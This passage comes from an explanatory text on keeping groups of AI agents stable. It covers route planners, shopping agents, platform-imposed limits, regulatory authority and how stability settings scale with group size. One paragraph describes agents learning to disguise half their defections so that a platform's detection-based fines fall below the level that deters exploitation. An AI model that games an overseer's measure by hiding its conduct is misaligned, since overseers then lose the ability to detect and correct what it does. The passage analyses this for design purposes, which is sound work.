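Yet variety can destabilise a group. The crowd of route planners settles if every program adjusts with a step of h = 0.1. If about 23% of them are replaced by programs with h = 2, the average step passes the limit of 0.53 and everyone's travel times start to swing. Differences in goals can have the same effect. Shopping agents that all prefer the busiest shop, because it has the most reviews, will settle on one. If half of them prefer the quietest shop instead, the half that prefers the busiest will keep chasing the other half, much as in matching pennies. An operator who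 wants variety for safety would do better to mix models that make different mistakes than to mix adjustment speeds or opposing goals.

### When the levers fail

Each of these measures needs someone with the power to apply it. Amazon could have capped the price of a textbook because both sellers used its site. On 6 May 2010 the exchange could halt its own contract but not the shares falling elsewhere, and the SEC had to impose one rule on every US market. Agents that belong to different owners and meet across many platforms may have no common authority at all. Until they do, an owner who slows its own agents puts only itself at a disadvantage.

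Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, points out that a designer may control an agent's access to tools, computing power and transactions even without knowing its goals or abilities or seeing what it does. Platforms have this kind of control, but it is of little use to someone who wants to influence agents on other people's platforms.

Agents can also learn to satisfy the designer's measure without doing what the designer wants. For example, a platform can fine only the defections it detects. With a fine of 2.5 points, an agent does better by cooperating, whatever its opponent does, only if the platform catches more than 80% of defections. If agents learn to disguise half of their defections, the expected fine falls to 1.25 points, a level at which one agent tends to exploit the other. Better evidence, such as the delivery records in WildRegistry,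 makes disguise harder, but the sites in WildRegistry could still optimise for citations.

A setting that works in a small test may fail in a larger group. In the fully connected network games of Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, the formula guarantees stability above a temperature of 14 for 15 agents, but only above 149 for 150 agents. The critical mass for overturning a convention among language-model agents also changed with group size. Tests at 15, 50 and 150 agents would show whether the required setting is levelling off or still changing.
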